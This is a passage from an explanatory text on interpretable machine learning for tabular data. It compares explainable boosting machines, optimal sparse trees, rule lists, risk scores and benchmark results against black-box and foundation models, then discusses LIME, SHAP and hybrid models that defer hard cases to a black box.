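| Shape of the problem | Many models are about equally good | No two different sets of applicants have exactly the same average value, except identical applicants from different groups |
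| Measure of success | Error over all cases | Value and group share of those accepted, at every acceptance rate |
| Meaning of "simple" | A smaller class of models, close to the good complex ones | Cells that fix some features and ignore the rest |

Under the assumption about averages, merging different applicants always loses something, but the loss can be arbitrarily small. Kleinberg and Mullainathan set no minimum for the improvement, and their proof sometimes moves only a small fraction of one kind of applicant. A simple rule could therefore be improvable in their sense and still be within a hundredth of a point of the best model, well inside any Rashomon set. Their theorem doesn't apply to the lamp, because two of the four combinations give it exactly the same chance of being on.

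Their more general version also applies to models that aren't readable. It covers any rule that ignores group membership, puts applicants with different true values in the same cell, and gives each cell its average. The bank's ten-line score is such a rule if the bank assigns each total its average repayment rate. A boosted ensemble, though a black box, is also such a rule if it has no access to some relevant column. These rules can be improved because they discard information.

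Knowing the true values exactly also removes estimation error, the only part of the error that a restriction can reduce. Twenty yes-or-no features and two groups make about two million kinds of applicant. A bank with 50,000 past loans has no records of most of them, so it cannot tell which ones to move out of their cells. A better rule exists, but the bank may not be able to find it from those records.

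## Data in tables: how interpretable models are trained and how close they come

Even if a good interpretable model exists for a table of past loans, an algorithm still has to find it. Researchers have written algorithms for several kinds of interpretable model, including sums of curves, short decision trees, rule lists and points scores. Benchmarks on hundreds of public tables now give some idea of how close these models come to black boxes in accuracy.

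### The explainable boosting machine

In a plain weighted sum, a feature can only push the prediction steadily in one direction. If age lowers the risk of default, every extra year has to lower it by the same amount. An additive model replaces the weight with a curve, so the risk can fall until the age of fifty and then level off. The explainable boosting machine, which grew out of work that Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2013, learns one curve per feature and adds terms for a few pairs of features:

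*g*(prediction) = β₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here β₀ is a constant, *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the height of feature *i*'s curve at the applicant's value, and the second sum covers only the selected pairs. If the model predicts an amount, *g* leaves it unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, *g* converts the probability *p* into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In an invented example, the constant is −1.9, and an applicant's missed payments contribute 1.2, her income −0.4, and the pair of age and length of employment 0.3. The total is log-odds of −0.8, or a 31% risk of default. The loan officer can see what each part contributed.

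Training uses boosting, like the bank's thousand-tree ensemble, but each tree may use only one feature.

1. The algorithm starts from a constant prediction and calculates the remaining errors.
2. It fits a tiny tree to those errors using only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve.
3. It recalculates the errors and does the same for the second feature, then the third. After the last feature it goes back to the first, and it repeats this cycle up to thousands of times.
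4. It adds up all the trees that used the same feature. Their sum depends on that feature alone, so one curve replaces them all.

The rotation matters when features are correlated. If the algorithm always picked the most useful feature, it might attribute to income the whole effect that income shares with education, and the curve for education would look misleadingly flat. Cycling through the features in small steps divides the shared effect between income and education.

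Thirty features form 435 pairs, too many for anyone to read, so the algorithm holds the finished curves fixed and runs a quick test on each pair. The test splits each feature into a low and a high part and measures how much the averages of the four resulting cells would reduce the remaining error. The algorithm keeps the highest-ranked pairs and boosts terms for them in the same rotating way. In the earlier example of the lamp with two switches, with 10% of the records wrong, both curves are flat and the mean squared error is 0.25. The four cells lower it to 0.09, so the test detects the pair.

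Pair terms make the model harder to read. In a bicycle-rental example from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), a reader who wants to know the effect of the hour of day has to combine one curve with seven two-dimensional surfaces. The paper proposes instead giving a feature several curves, each used under a simple condition, such as one for working days and one for days off. On the rental data, this closed 83% of the gap in error between a model with curves alone and one with pair terms. The method matched or beat the explainable boosting machine on more than half of 24 datasets.

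### Optimal sparse trees

CART, the method behind the single trees in Breiman's comparison, chooses one question at a time and never reconsiders an earlier choice. GOSDT (generalized optimal sparse decision trees), which a group around Rudin and Margo Seltzer developed, compares whole trees instead. It looks for the tree that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves.

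A leaf is an end point of the tree, where it makes a prediction, and λ is the penalty added to the tree's score for each leaf. With 1,000 past applicants and λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than ten mistakes to be worth adding. For the lamp, a tree with a single leaf scores 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51. Splitting on one switch gives 0.52, which is worse, but the full tree with four leaves scores 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14, and GOSDT finds it.

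There are far too many trees to check individually, so GOSDT uses bounds to rule out most of them. Suppose the best loan tree found so far has four leaves and makes 130 mistakes, which gives it a score of 0.17.

- If one leaf misclassifies only eight applicants, splitting it further can save at most 0.008, while the additional leaf costs 0.01. GOSDT can skip every tree that splits this leaf.
- Some applicants have identical records but different outcomes, so any tree gets some of them wrong. If this makes 90 mistakes unavoidable, a tree with eight leaves scores at least 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17. No tree with eight or more leaves can then beat the current best.
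- Asking about savings and then about jobs leads to the same groups of applicants as asking in the opposite order. GOSDT solves the problem for each group once and reuses the answer.

Once the bounds have eliminated every other tree, the remaining one is provably the best for that λ. The proof covers only the training data, so the tree may still do worse than another on new applicants. GOSDT also accepts only yes-or-no features, so someone has to turn income into questions such as "below 20,000?". A later version takes these cut-offs from a boosted ensemble, so training the readable model involves a black box.

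### The CORELS rule list and COMPAS

A rule list checks conditions in a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides the case. CORELS, from some of the same researchers, builds one by minimising the error plus a penalty for each rule, again using bounds. It chooses from rules that another program has already extracted from the data. According to teaching slides by the German institute appliedAI, its practical limit is about 30 features.

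The best-known CORELS list predicts whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

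Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret commercial tool, which can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Both are right about two thirds of the time. Anyone can also see what is objectionable about the list, for example that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with a clean record.

The comparison with COMPAS does not by itself show how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable, because COMPAS is a product for courts in many places, while CORELS learned from records in the county where the researchers tested it. The developers of CORELS also trained random forests and other standard learners on the same records, which provides better evidence. These models were no more accurate than CORELS either, as the theory about noisy outcomes would suggest.

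### Integer risk scores

Doctors have used scores like the bank's ten-line one for decades. A recent example, 2HELPS2B, estimates the risk of a seizure in hospital patients whose brain activity is continuously monitored. A patient gets one point for an earlier seizure, one for each of four patterns in the recording, such as any pattern that repeats more than twice a second, and two for brief bursts of rhythmic activity. The doctor adds up the points and looks up the risk for that total.

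| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a seizure (%) | under 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 | over 95 |

A patient with an earlier seizure and brief bursts has three points and a risk of 50%. The log-odds equal the number of points minus three, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. According to AppliedAI, the score is as accurate as the state of the art.

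A computer could produce such a score by fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding the weights, but rounding can introduce large errors. Three items with weights of 0.4 would all round to zero, although together they are worth more than a point. The algorithm behind 2HELPS2B therefore searches directly among whole-number scores, with a penalty for each item used. This is harder than fitting a regression because the computer cannot improve the model by small continuous adjustments, which is also why GOSDT is slower than CART.

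### Benchmarks of small and additive models

Researchers were comparing simple and complex models before these algorithms existed. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand found that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of public datasets.

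INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* compares the accuracy of interpretable and black-box models on 90 tables with yes-or-no outcomes. The interpretable models were trees, rule sets and logistic regressions with at most seven leaves, rules or coefficients, a limit chosen because psychologists often give seven as the number of items people can hold in mind. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks, support vector machines (which draw curved boundaries between classes) and versions of the interpretable models with more than 50 parts. For each table, the study compared the best interpretable model with the best black box.

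The best black box won on 62 of the 90 tables (68.89%). The difference was small for most tables and very large for a few, and on a few others the small models were far ahead, so an average would describe hardly any of the tables well. The INSEAD article tells managers that an interpretable model would have sacrificed no accuracy in "almost 70 percent" of cases. That does not fit this result, and could be true only if small losses count as no loss.

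The researchers also looked for properties of the tables that would explain the loss of accuracy. The loss was larger where no straight boundary separates the two classes, and smaller where more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome. The second result again fits the argument that noise favours simple models. Small models also did slightly better on average when trained on a black box's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some of the noise.

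This study probably understates how accurate both black-box and interpretable models can be, since it included neither boosted ensembles nor explainable boosting machines. It also chose the best models by their results on the test data, which makes all the best scores look somewhat better than they would on new cases.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) gave additive models a better chance in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common learners on 20 tables, in 68,500 training runs with an extensive search for good settings, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. This is a modest claim, because a strict trade-off would require the black box to win every time, and a few exceptions are enough to refute it. A bank could still lose accuracy on its own table by choosing an additive model.

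*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of interpretable methods. It tests 16 methods, nine for predicting numbers (regression) and seven for yes-or-no outcomes (classification), on 216 real-world tables in more than 700,000 training runs. It limits decision trees to a depth of six so that people can still read them.

For regression, the ranking was clear. The explainable boosting machine came first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, came next, along with an additive neural network called IGANN and a regression on products and powers of the features. Trees and plain linear models did worse. The ranking was similar when the researchers tested the models on a range of outcomes missing from the training data. Properties of a table, such as how nearly linear it is, also helped predict which of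 two methods would do better on it.

For classification, Billa and colleagues found no such order. The explainable boosting machine was slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, was clearly worse, but the rest overlapped in performance, and the properties of a table barely helped in choosing between them. A bank that wants to predict defaults therefore has to try several methods on its own records.

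They also measured what they call an "interpretability tax" in computing time. GOSDT took about a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary tree, and its trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate. IGANN was the slowest method. Linear models and ordinary trees, which are also readable, were among the fastest. The extra time went into searching for small trees or fitting flexible curves.

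Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with one another, so their results do not measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model over a black box. They do show which interpretable model to use in that comparison. A study that compares a black box with linear regression will overstate the loss if an explainable boosting machine would have been more accurate than linear regression.

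### How far ahead the strongest black boxes are

The best source for comparing interpretable models with the strongest unrestricted ones is TabArena, a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets for it and kept the 51 they considered realistic prediction tasks. They tested most methods with the default settings and with 200 random alternatives, and also combined the predictions of several settings. In total, they trained about 25 million models, which took about 15 years of computing time.

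TabArena ranks methods by Elo rating, a system from chess. Each dataset counts as a match between two methods, which the one with the lower error wins. A method with a 400-point lead over another is expected to win ten times for every loss. A random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000 points. A second measure shows how large the differences in error are. It is the percentage by which the lowest error of any method on a dataset is below the given method's error, averaged across datasets.

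Tabular foundation models have since overtaken the conventional neural networks and boosted trees that led in 2025. These models are neural networks trained in advance, mostly on huge numbers of artificial tables. A bank would give such a network its past loans, their outcomes and a new application, and get back a prediction without further training. This process produces no separate formula for the bank's loans that anyone could inspect.

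The 2026 figures below come from a leaderboard of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The paper was published at the end of October and also presents the team's own foundation model. LightGBM is a widely used program for boosted trees, and RealMLP is the neural network that led in 2025. LightGBM, RealMLP and the explainable boosting machine are all shown in their strongest form, with tuned settings and combined predictions.

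| Method | Elo, 2025 | Elo, October 2026 | Shortfall, 2025 (%) | Shortfall, October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,292 | 1,254 | 14.4 | 20.6 |
| LightGBM | 1,532 | 1,411 | 8.3 | 17.1 |
| RealMLP | 1,569 | 1,476 | 6.4 | 15.1 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | – | 1,859 | – | 7.6 |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | – | 1,957 | – | 4.4 |

The gap between the explainable boosting machine and the best model widened from 277 rating points in 2025 to 703 by late 2026. Over that period, the share of datasets on which it could be expected to beat the best model fell from about one in six to fewer than one in fifty. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives the TabPFN-3.5 model a rating of 1,866, nearly the same as Cheng and colleagues do, and ranks a slower version, which they do not list, even higher.

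Elo ratings depend on which methods compete, so the ratings from the two years are not fully comparable. LightGBM's lead over the explainable boosting machine shrank from 240 to 156 points, even though both competed in both years. The shortfall also tends to grow when more methods compete, because one of them may win a dataset by luck. But shortfalls also differ widely within the 2026 ranking, from 20.6% for the explainable boosting machine to 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular.

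For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena pairs each applicant who defaults with each one who repays, and measures error as the share of pairs a model ranks in the wrong order. If the bank's additive model ranked 80% of pairs correctly, removing a fifth of its error would raise this to about 84%. How much that difference matters to a bank might depend on the size of its loans. The gap may also be smaller on the bank's own loans than on the average table, because lending records are noisy.

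These results weaken the claim by Rudin and colleagues that most algorithms perform similarly on tables. The claim was easier to defend when they made it in 2021, because no foundation model this strong existed. The leaderboard includes no integer scores, rule lists or GOSDT trees, so the results do not show how much accuracy a bank would lose with a ten-line score. TabArena also leaves out data that change over time. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets, includes such data but has no results for the explainable boosting machine, so it cannot show whether the foundation models would keep their lead over that model on a bank's customers next year.

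### A foundation model that shows its examples

One way to narrow this gap is to make a foundation model easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) does this with an earlier foundation model, TabICL. The new version, KernelICL, keeps most of the network but replaces its last step. The network converts each applicant, past or new, into a list of 512 numbers. KernelICL compares the new applicant's list with those of all past applicants and gives more weight to those with similar lists. The prediction is the weighted average of the past applicants' outcomes. If four past applicants have weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first and third defaulted, the predicted risk is 70%.

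An officer can check four past cases but not four thousand, so Miftachov and colleagues measure the effective number of examples behind a prediction. They use perplexity, exp(−Σ *w*ᵢ log *w*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ is the weight of example *i*. Five equal weights give a perplexity of 5, and the four weights above give about 3. The table below shows average results on 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

| Last step of the model | Accuracy (%) | Effective share of the training examples (%) |
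|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network layers | 82.91 | – |
| Weights that fall smoothly with distance | 82.87 | 28.6 |
| Nearest neighbours, with their number tuned for accuracy | 82.79 | 11.9 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 81.28 | 0.3 |

Turning the last step into a weighted average barely reduced accuracy. But 28.6% of 1,000 past loans is still 286 examples, more than anyone would read to understand one decision. Limiting the model to five examples lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points compared with ordinary layers. The full version of TabICL, which averages many runs, reached 83.33% accuracy, about two points above the version with five examples.

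KernelICL selects its five neighbours better than a traditional nearest-neighbour method, which compares the raw columns. In a test on diabetes records, KernelICL was right for 75.3% of patients, compared with 68.8% for the traditional method. KernelICL's neighbours were especially similar in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors in the medical literature.

The network that decides which applicants are similar is still a black box. An officer can see which five earlier borrowers the prediction rests on, but not why the network chose them. Miftachov and colleagues did not test whether seeing these borrowers helps anyone. TabICL is no longer among the strongest models. In the October 2026 ranking for classification, it had 1,405 points, compared with 1,929 for the leader and 1,302 for the explainable boosting machine.

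### Why benchmarks give different answers

The choice of baseline can decide whether a trade-off appears. In the October 2026 ranking, the explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model, is 81 points ahead of random forests with the same amount of tuning, so a comparison with the forests that Breiman championed shows no trade-off. The same model is moderately behind LightGBM and loses to Kumo-Tabular nearly every time. The choice of interpretable model matters just as much. A tuned linear model has only 988 points, and a study that used it to represent all interpretable models would find a much larger loss of accuracy.

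Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. With default settings, the explainable boosting machine scores 1,192 points and LightGBM 1,184, which is nearly the same. After tuning and combining several settings, they score 1,254 and 1,411. A small lender with no specialists might therefore lose no accuracy by choosing the explainable boosting machine, while a bank with a data-science team would lose some. Combining several explainable boosting machines also leaves more pair terms to read, so part of the 1,254 comes at the expense of interpretability. With the best single setting, the score is 1,220.

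Uneven tuning can also reverse a result. The developers of IGANN reported that it could outperform the explainable boosting machine, particularly on small tables. Billa and colleagues found the opposite, and attribute the difference to the earlier experiment, which allowed the explainable boosting machine no pair terms.

TabArena leaves out feature engineering, which means creating informative new columns from existing ones, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that including it could change the ranking. Feature engineering may help interpretable models more than flexible ones, since flexible models can find many combinations of columns without it. In the lamp example, adding a column that records whether the two switches are in different positions would recover all the accuracy that the plain additive model loses. A benchmark with fixed tables also cannot measure gains like those in Rudin's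 electrical-grid project.

The size of the gap also depends on the metric. An Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model that is better by a hundredth of a point on every dataset gets a very high rating. In the October 2026 ranking, the explainable boosting machine trails the leader by 1,245 points in regression and 627 in classification. Yet its average shortfall is smaller in regression, at 16.4% compared with 22.1%, although the two tasks measure error differently.

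Some metrics also put small models at a disadvantage. A tree with four leaves can give only four risk estimates, so many applicants tie. TabArena's metric for yes-or-no outcomes penalises those ties because it measures how well a model ranks applicants. If the bank only has to accept or refuse each applicant, the ties do no harm as long as the tree sorts applicants correctly into those two groups.

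## Keeping the complex model: explanations added afterwards, and simple rules for the easy cases

A bank that would lose accuracy by switching to an interpretable model could keep its ensemble and still try to make its decisions understandable. It could attach a post-hoc explanation to every prediction, which leaves accuracy unchanged, but the explanations may be wrong. It could also use readable rules for the easy applications and pass the rest to the ensemble. The rule used to decide an easy case correctly explains that decision, but accuracy may fall.

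### What LIME and SHAP compute for one applicant

Suppose the ensemble estimates an applicant's risk of default at 42%. She has missed payments and started her job recently, both of which are unusual. The bank can rerun the ensemble on copies of her record, replacing one or both facts with the usual values (no missed payments, a long-held job).

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a small linear formula to such predictions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* If *f* is the black box and *g* a candidate formula, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

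Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*).

The sum runs over the copies *z*. The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble the real applicant, and in this invented example each change to the record halves it. Ω penalises complexity and might rule out formulas with more than ten features.

| Facts kept in the record | Ensemble's risk (%) | Weight | Risk from LIME's formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
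| Missed payments and new job | 42 | 1 | 40 |
| Missed payments only | 20 | ½ | 24 |
| New job only | 14 | ½ | 18 |
| Neither | 10 | ¼ | 2 |

The best formula starts at 2% and adds 22 points for missed payments and 16 for a new job. The loan officer learns that both facts count against the applicant and that the missed payments matter more. But the formula is 2 points off for the applicant and 8 points off for someone with neither problem. No formula of this kind could match all four predictions, because in the ensemble the two facts together count against an applicant much more than the sum of their separate effects.

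The contributions also depend on the weights LIME gives the copies. If each change cut a copy's weight to a tenth, the contributions would be about 26 and 20 points. With thirty columns, LIME cannot try every possible copy, so it draws a random sample, and a second run may give different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

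SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides a prediction among the features with a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. It adds the facts one at a time. Starting from the ordinary risk of 10%, the missed payments add 10 points and the new job then adds 22. In the opposite order, the new job adds 4 points and the missed payments add 28. SHAP averages over the orders, which gives 19 points for the missed payments and 13 for the new job. For *d* features, the contribution of feature *i* is

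φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *S* runs over all sets of the other features and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known.

The two contributions add up to 32 percentage points, the difference between 10% and 42%. Lundberg and Lee show that only one way of dividing a prediction among features always adds up like this, gives nothing to missing features, and never lowers a feature's share when the model changes to rely on it more.

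With thirty features there are about a billion sets *S*, so programs estimate the result. They also need a way to fill in unknown features. The example used a single ordinary value. A common alternative averages over other applicants' values as if the features were independent, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of SHAP that treat unknown features differently.

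Even when the contributions add up exactly, they do not fully describe the model. An officer who reads that missed payments contributed 19 points might expect the risk without them to be 23%, but the ensemble would predict 14%.

### Rudin's objection

Neither method changes the ensemble, whose predictions are still correct for 88% of the bank's applicants. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) note that such methods preserve predictive accuracy, but that explanations produced by a stand-in model may be less faithful to the original model.

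Rudin argues that if an explanation always agreed with the black box, the bank could replace the black box with the explanation. If they agree only 90% of the time, the officer cannot tell which tenth of the explanations is wrong. The bank also has to check two models for mistakes instead of one.

The claim that a perfect explanation would replace the black box applies best to explanations of a whole model, such as a tree fitted to all the ensemble's outputs. LIME produces a new formula for each applicant, so the bank would still need the ensemble to produce the formulas, even if each were exact for similar applicants. The claim about the one case in ten is too strong when the explanation makes predictions of its own, because a computer can compare its prediction with the ensemble's for each applicant and withhold the explanation when they differ. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly suggest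 showing LIME's users an estimate of how well the formula fits.

It is harder to check whether the explanation and the black box agree for the same reasons. Rudin's example is the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting new arrests. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores. Because the linear model gave weight to race, ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears not to be linear, and that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear approximation could use race even if COMPAS does not. She would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

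Explanations also do not simplify the black box's input. If clerks mistype 1% of the 130 or more answers that COMPAS requires, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

### What a partial explanation is good for

A summary may still be good enough for a limited purpose, such as choosing between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. On web pages about the same subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Test accuracy alone would have favoured the worse classifier, but people recruited online, with no expertise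 in machine learning, mostly chose the better one after seeing explanations of both classifiers' predictions for a few posts.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier that called an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who suspected it was using the snow rose from 12 to 25.

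These explanations did not have to be complete to be useful, though partial ones are better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If an explanation includes even one irrelevant word, that is a good reason to distrust the classifier. A list of sensible words is much weaker evidence that the classifier works properly, because the explanation may leave out the feature that causes trouble.

A refused applicant may only want to know what to dispute. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under the EU's data-protection law, experts found SHAP charts confusing, and two thought the charts might mislead people. The study also reports the view that customers could use the charts to contest a decision, because they would show where to ask further questions.

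Rudin's objection is strongest where an interpretable alternative exists, as it does for a bank that predicts defaults from a table. In *Position*, which Rudin co-wrote, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) accept that many large models, including language models, have no known interpretable equivalent. Post-hoc methods are often the only tools for understanding these models.

### How data scientists use these tools

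In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine census data and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six worked with an additive model and its curves, and five with a boosted ensemble and SHAP charts. The researchers tested whether these displays helped the data scientists notice six common problems, several of which the researchers had planted. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age, which produced a sharp peak in the predictions at 38.

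Only four participants questioned the peak. One participant who saw it on the additive model's curve wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds gave favourable ratings. People with more experience of machine learning were more cautious.

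Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less effort than the ensemble's SHAP charts. The additive model was right 90.7% of the time and the ensemble 90.4%, so on these data the ensemble was harder to explain without being more accurate. But participants also misused the additive model's charts, even though these showed exactly what the model computed, so a faithful explanation can still fail to inform its readers.

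Explanations can also contradict each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online study for the same paper, participants either settled the conflict arbitrarily, for example by choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to settle it.

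Moshkovitz and colleagues found similar habits among 34 researchers and practitioners. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to use, while 29% cited rigorous research behind it. Almost a quarter had not checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. Three quarters still found the explanations at least moderately helpful. Satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. The participants in Kaur's study had also been pleased with charts they misread.

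Better fidelity scores may not solve this. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied people who review cases of fraud and other risks. They found that standard scores did not predict which explanations the reviewers would find clear, and that explanations made reviewers more confident but not more accurate.

### Companion rule lists

Fidelity is no longer a problem when the rule people read also makes the decision. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) pairs a black box with a rule list. When a rule covers a case, the user can accept its prediction or ask for the black box's, which is usually more accurate but comes without an explanation. The most accurate rules come first, so the list begins with the easy cases. In a customer credit example, most of the loss in accuracy comes from the last part of the list.

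| Rules the user accepts | Customers decided by a rule (%) | Accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The first | 40 | 0.2 |
| The first two | 70 | 0.3 |
| The whole list | 100 | 2.8 |

Plotting accuracy against the share of cases decided by rules gives what Pan and colleagues call the transparency–accuracy curve. They don't know in advance how much transparency a user will want, so they train the list to maximise the area under the whole curve, minus a penalty for each rule. If *T*ₘ is the share of cases decided by the first *m* rules and *A*ₘ the resulting accuracy, the area is

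½ Σ (*A*ₘ + *A*ₘ₋₁)(*T*ₘ − *T*ₘ₋₁).

This area is the average accuracy over all levels of transparency. If the black box in the credit example were right 88% of the time and the losses were in percentage points, the area would be about 87.4%. To find a good list, the program repeatedly adds, removes, swaps or replaces rules at random, and becomes less likely over time to accept changes that make the list worse.

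With random forests as the black box, these lists had a larger area on seven of eight public data sets than lists trained separately by either CORELS or another method. The margins were mostly small. On census data, for example, the areas were 0.851 for the companion list, 0.847 for the other method and 0.835 for CORELS.

One of the lists predicts from a survey whether a child will commit an offence. Its first rule covers 83.7% of the children and is right 93.3% of the time, the same as the black box. Its last rule covers 2.6% and is right 52.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the black box. Following all the rules would lower overall accuracy by about 1.1 points, and nearly half of that loss comes from the last rule. A user who accepted only the first rule would have a readable decision for about five in six children without losing accuracy.

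The curve assumes that users accept the first few rules consistently. A loan officer who looked at both predictions and chose the one she preferred might be more or less accurate than the curve shows.

Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people to choose between a rule and a black box, and discarded ten responses that failed a check. Each participant saw 12 predictions, with the estimated accuracy of both options. About 80% would accept the rule if its accuracy was up to 4% lower in relative terms, or 3.5 percentage points lower than a black box with 88% accuracy. When the relative loss was 5%, about another fifth switched to the black box. At least 30% still preferred the rule when the loss was 25%.

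People therefore differed widely in how much accuracy they would give up, which supports leaving the choice to the user. Most participants were students of computer science or business, with an average age of 28. Wrong predictions had no consequences for them, so a loan officer or an applicant might choose differently.

### Multistage defer trees

Rudin's own group now works on hybrids too. In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026), Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, including Rudin, write that a single well-trained tree can match a black box in some settings, mainly noisy ones, but that a gap remains on other data. They therefore accept that a trade-off sometimes exists for single trees, which is consistent with Rudin's claim that one is not "necessarily" present.

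In a defer tree, each leaf either makes a prediction or passes its cases on. Training minimises

number of errors + η × number of deferred cases + τ × number of splits.

Suppose a leaf contains 100 past applicants. A single prediction for all of them would be wrong 20 times, while the ensemble is wrong 12 times. If η is 0.05, the total penalty for deferring is 12 + 5 = 17, which is less than 20, so the leaf defers. If η is 0.1, the total is 12 + 10 = 22, so the leaf makes its own prediction.

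The deferred cases then go to a second tree, and those it also defers may go to a third. Only the cases that every tree defers reach the black box. Growing the first tree further would mean adding tests to each deferring leaf separately, whereas a new tree can apply one test to all the deferred cases together.

The trees may defer the wrong cases to the black box. A black box looks especially accurate where it has overfitted the training data, so a tree may defer exactly the cases that the black box will get wrong in future. Heile and colleagues therefore keep the other cases in the training data at each stage, giving less weight to those further from the deferred ones.

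The next table shows the accuracy of three models on five of the data sets: a single tree, a multistage model that sends at most a quarter of cases to XGBoost (a widely used program for boosted trees), and XGBoost alone.

| Data set | Single tree (%) | Multistage (%) | XGBoost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 70.5 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Census income | 86.0 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| California | 88.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
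| Wine | 83.4 | 87.9 | 88.6 |
| Rl | 76.1 | 79.7 | 82.8 |

On the credit data, the single tree trails XGBoost by less than the margin of uncertainty, as expected from the argument about noise, so deferring can improve accuracy only slightly. On the wine data, the multistage model closes most of a gap of more than five points. On the last data set, it closes only about half of the gap.

When the multistage models could defer about 40% of cases, they came within 2% of XGBoost's accuracy on all 25 data sets. Earlier hybrids had to defer most cases to get that close. Deferring 40% still leaves a large share of decisions without a readable reason, and a 2% difference in accuracy may matter to a bank. XGBoost is also no longer among the strongest black boxes, although the method would work with a stronger one. Heile and colleagues measure readability by the number of questions a case passes through,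 which does not show whether people understand the answers.

### Deciding how to place donated kidneys

In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, published in October, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid on a problem with much higher stakes. In the United States, coordinators offer each donated kidney to patients on the waiting list one after another, while the organ deteriorates. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 never reached a patient. Coordinators can place a difficult kidney faster by leaving the standard order, but this is unfair to the patients they skip.

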